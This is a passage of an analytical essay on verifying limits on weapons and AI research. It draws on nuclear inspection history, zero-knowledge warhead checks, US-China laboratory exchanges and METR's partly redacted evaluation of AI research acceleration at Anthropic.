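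Zarka said that losing the whole group would delay Iran by several years. David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, replied that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, expected that blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students would work out the rest. If tacit knowledge matters as much as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, losing experienced people could slow a project considerably, especially if they had not trained successors. But a large country can train new scientists, and the killings may make its government want a weapon more.

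The dispute is hard to settle because the same campaign damaged Iran's enrichment plants and disrupted inspections. Any delay could come from the damage to equipment as much as from the loss of the scientists. The killings also raise serious legal and moral objections, since international law generally protects civilians from deliberate attack. Lawyers disagree about whether some of the scientists counted as part of Iran's military effort.

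### What made some limits enforceable

Limits on research held up best when the research had to produce something that outsiders could detect. The ABM Treaty restricted outdoor tests, and test shafts in the Kalahari revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons program. In Iran, inspectors had more success with uranium particles than with questions about calculations. Where research left only documents, files or memories, inspectors depended on a defector, a theft or a government that wanted to be believed.

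Political circumstances mattered just as much. Iraq accepted inspectors in its offices because it had lost a war, and it still hid documents from them. South Africa and Libya opened their programmes because they expected to gain from proving that the work had ended. Iran was under heavy sanctions but had not chosen to open its programme, and it kept inspectors out of Parchin for years. These cases are few and differ in many ways, but none shows a powerful country giving foreign inspectors free access to research it still wants to pursue.

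The United States and China would be in the same position as the two superpowers at Geneva. Neither has lost a war to the other, and both want to keep their AI programmes. Interviews like those MIRI proposes would work much better if each government wanted to prove it had stopped than if it was looking for an advantage.

A very large training run is probably the closest thing in AI to a field test, though it is harder to recognise from outside. An experiment on a few chips is closer to the simulations that Section T banned, and the negotiators never agreed on how to inspect for those.

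## Whether compliance can be shown without giving the methods away

The IAEA let only inspectors from nuclear-armed countries study Libya's weapon drawings, because checking a design means learning it. Inspecting secret work usually risks revealing some of it, and governments refuse many inspections for that reason. Researchers have spent decades looking for ways to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement without revealing anything else. They have made the most progress with nuclear warheads, where both sides can say exactly what the inspectors need to confirm.

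### Why access exposes secrets

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare when arms races cost so much. They argued that a government needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. In Daley's summary, the problem is worst when satellites can't show whether a rival is complying and inspectors have to enter sites that mix forbidden and permitted work.

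Even a list of missiles has this drawback. Mayhew and colleagues point out that detailed, current data about a country's weapons helps a rival target them as well as verify a treaty. Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had a more direct reason to worry. It had certainly deceived the United Nations weapons inspectors, but it also complained that some of them were spies, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover among them. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq the month before.

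Suppose inspectors' access is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If the inspecting government needs at least 40 to feel confident and the host can tolerate up to 60, they can agree on any level in between. If the inspecting government needs at least 60 and the host can tolerate only 40, they can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer a limit to an arms race.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later explained why a deal is especially hard for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. If outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart, inspectors need more access to check. If the technology is also common in civilian industry, each visit exposes more unrelated secrets, so the host will allow less access. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full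 of commercial secrets. Partly for this reason, the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley notes that ordinary political disputes also contributed.

Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between silos and fermenters. They are visible industrial sites, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or which sites work for its intelligence agencies. Algorithms seem closer to fermenters, because one training method can produce a harmless chatbot or a hacking tool, and a company may use it in every product it makes. But a compact algorithm is easier to copy than a fermenter, because an inspector who understands it can start using it at home.

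### How the problem feeds on itself in AI

In his August 2026 essay, Daley works through this problem for an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if something looked wrong. The two governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

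He assumes that both governments want to be warned of surprises, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to take part. He accepts that no monitoring technology can create a shared interest in restraint.

Daley's main claim is that attempts to solve one verification problem can worsen another. Suppose China fears that American analysts will learn too much from its chip records and provides less detail. American officials then become less certain that China is complying, and opponents of the agreement in Washington use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more, which gives China a stronger reason to withhold data.

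Better AI could speed up this cycle. It might find an undeclared training run in sparse data, but it might also combine the same data with satellite pictures, power use and hiring to work out when a laboratory ran its experiments. China would also have to consider what future systems could extract from the records it handed over today.

How much doubt to accept is a political judgement that technical evidence can't settle. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a complete ban emphasised the assumptions that made a test easiest to hide. He expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified.

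Daley's essay is an argument about what could happen, and nuclear history includes some movement in the other direction, toward more access for inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means to verify their treaties. By 1987 they had agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile bases. Those inspectors were counting large objects, though, and could do so without learning how to build a missile.

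Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate what inspectors need to know from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore other information would not be enough. He also wants engineers to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other sources.

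Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a precise figure if inspectors ask enough questions. Suppose a company's methods are between 1 and 1,000 times as efficient as a public baseline, and the company will say only whether they exceed a figure the inspectors name. If the inspectors halve the remaining range with each question, ten answers are enough to find the multiple to within about one. A good filter therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the detail in each answer.

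Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that filterability would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government. That government could also combine the official results with its own intelligence agencies' findings.

### Yes-or-no checks on warheads

Information barriers for nuclear warhead inspections are an early form of filter. They show inspectors only whether a radiation reading meets an agreed standard. Mayhew and colleagues describe two kinds of check. An attribute check tests whether properties such as the energy of the gamma rays fall within set ranges. A pass reveals a good deal about the warhead if the ranges are narrow, but some other radioactive object might also pass if they are wide. A template check compares the item with a reference warhead and reports only whether they match.

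From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked under the Trilateral Initiative on an attribute system meant to let the agency monitor surplus weapon material without learning secrets about it. By the end they had considered approaches only for plutonium. The project lost political support, and the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, which means confirming that it measures what it is supposed to.

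Authentication is difficult because each side has reason to distrust the machine. The host worries that it secretly stores the detailed reading, while the inspectors worry that it will report a pass whatever it measures. Both need to examine it, but whoever handles it last could tamper with it. From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway worked on practical procedures for monitoring the dismantlement of a warhead, and they then continued with the United States and Sweden until 2019.

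Some researchers would avoid measuring warheads. Under one proposal, the Warhead Passport, inspectors would use seals and sensors to follow declared warheads between declared sites without ever confirming what was inside. This would expose fewer secrets but also prove less, much like a registry that records where AI chips are but not what they are used for.

### The zero-knowledge proposal

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a template check that would never record the secret reading in the first place. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge protocol from cryptography. Such a protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In outline, their version works like this:

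1. Both sides accept one warhead as the template. Inspectors might pick it at random from the missiles on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.
2. Out of the inspectors' sight, the host prepares sets of detectors that already hold a count. At each position, this is an agreed total minus the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would let through.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set to place behind the template and which to place behind the item they are checking.
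4. A machine sends the same number of neutrons towards each object, and the detectors add those that get through to the count they already hold.
5. The inspectors read the totals. If the item matches the template, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one position, the host loads 700 beforehand. Where it lets 550 through, the host loads 450. The inspectors see about 1,000 at both positions and learn nothing about the object's shape or material. If a false item let 400 neutrons through at the first position instead of 300, the total there would be 1,100. A count of 1,000 varies randomly by about 32, its square root, so a difference of 100 would stand out.

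The random variation could itself reveal the secret figure. If the host loaded exactly 700 every time, only the other 300 neutrons would vary, by about 17, and inspectors who repeated the test could calculate the figure from that variation. The host therefore lets the loaded count vary randomly too, so that the totals vary in the same way everywhere.

The inspectors' random choice protects them against a dishonest host. A host could load one set of detectors to suit a false item, but that set would show the wrong totals if the inspectors placed it behind the template. With two sets, the host has a one-in-two chance of being caught in each round and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping ten rounds. The main risk to an honest host is a mistake, such as misaligning a warhead, which could produce uneven totals that reveal something about the warhead.

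The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Two years later Glaser, Goldston and other colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory with arrangements of metal cubes. Neither test used a real warhead. According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has yet used a system that checks the identity of warheads in this way. They consider zero-knowledge methods promising, but warn that the equipment may be complicated to use and is unfamiliar to most negotiators.

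### The American and Chinese weapon laboratories

Governments are more likely to trust such equipment if their scientists have developed it together. Siegfried Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that American and Chinese weapon laboratories began to cooperate on related problems in the 1990s. He directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and campaigned for the exchanges, so he knows the history well but is not neutral about it.

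The first contacts were visits by Chinese scientists in the 1970s. In 1990 China let five Americans tour its nuclear test site and several weapon facilities, although its officials knew that only two were full weapon scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker took a delegation to China's main weapon laboratory. That same week, without his knowledge, the laboratory carried out a nuclear test elsewhere in the country.

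Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and eventually cooperate on weapon safety, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Joint projects started in 1997 and included work on technology for verifying agreements. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

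That year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to the weapon laboratories. A Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons.

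In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

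A more cautious assessment by a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that Chinese spies had obtained classified warhead information, and that this had probably helped China's weapon programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

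American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged the contacts anyway, and China cut off all dealings with the laboratories for several years. In the mid-2000s a Chinese general offered to resume the programme if the United States stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would call it legal but not beneficial, so the weapon laboratories never returned to the original arrangement. Civilian institutes in China later resumed work with American laboratories on nuclear security. Meanwhile, China's weapon scientists continued to cooperate with their Russian counterparts.

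Hecker knows of no design that leaked through the official exchanges, so fear of leaks seems to have been enough to end them. But part of his account supports that fear. He believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained scientists and organised research, and that China later rebuilt its own weapon laboratory along similar lines. Visitors can learn such things without seeing a classified document. Similarly, inspectors at an AI company might notice which problems its best researchers were working on, even if nobody showed them any code.

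Daley points to a more successful example of technical cooperation, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used the results in the 1996 test ban. The work was probably easier to share because an earthquake detector reveals little about how to design a weapon. Daley thinks AI researchers would need to work in much shorter cycles.

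### What a protocol can confirm about AI

Zero-knowledge proofs on computers need no warhead or neutron source. One party holds some secret data w and wants to convince another of a public claim x. They first agree on a rule R for checking the data against the claim. The proof then shows that

R(x, w) = true

without revealing w. Suppose a company claims that a training run took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The secret data could be signed records from its chips, and the rule would check the signatures and add up the operations. An inspector would learn that the total was below the limit, but nothing about how the company trained the model. A similar proof might show that the company had used only methods from an approved list, such as the one MIRI proposes.

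Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve that lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Inspectors could use this to check that a company was giving customers the same model it had submitted for testing. Anthropic suggests that the proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

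The proofs still take a lot of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If inspectors asked for proof of one answer in every hundred, the total computing needed would rise by roughly 70% to 95%. FlashProve also covers only the use of a finished model, so proving how a company trained a model would be a separate problem.

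A more basic limit is that someone has to write the rule in advance. Nobody can write a rule to confirm that a company has found no important new algorithm, because the rule would have to cover methods that whoever wrote it had never seen. The warhead test avoids this problem by comparing warheads with a genuine one. A list of approved methods partly avoids it, because anything unlisted fails.

The result also depends on the data the owner supplies. Records from declared chips can't account for chips that inspectors don't know about, and no calculation can confirm that a researcher has not told a colleague about an idea.

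An information barrier for algorithms is conceivable. A company could load a training method into a sealed computer, which would train a small model on agreed data and report only whether the method exceeded a set level of efficiency. Governments could use the result to decide when to lower a compute threshold. But they would have to trust the computer, and they could not tell whether the company had submitted its best method. A small test might also underestimate a method that, like the transformer, helps most in large models.

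Any such system would probably have to become more intrusive over time. Mayhew and colleagues expect this for warheads, because hiding 10% of an arsenal matters much more when the limit is 100 warheads than when it is 4,000. Similarly, as better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, AI inspectors would need more detailed records, which would reveal more about the permitted work.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

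People can investigate questions that nobody has specified precisely enough for a machine to check, but they remember what they see. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

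Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers much less. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

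According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress. Such an estimate doesn't explain how a method works, but competitors might learn from it how much improvement was still possible and start looking for it. Governments would need the same information to keep a compute threshold up to date. If companies consider even a summary figure too sensitive to publish, they are unlikely to describe the methods behind it to foreign inspectors.

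The public evidence is much less precise than METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. It relies largely on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't judge the hidden evidence for themselves. Mowshowitz infers that it makes a stronger case, while METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

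METR's access still improved what the public knew. In a public report in August, Anthropic had estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

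The arrangement depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Such conflicts may be hard to avoid, because AI companies want to hire the people who understand the most advanced methods.

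Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. That would help the American government but give China no more assurance. The Chinese government could not check a redacted report by an American organisation, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give Chinese evaluators information it was withholding from its American competitors. The two governments could appoint a joint team and agree beforehand which conclusions it would publish, but its members would still know what they had seen.
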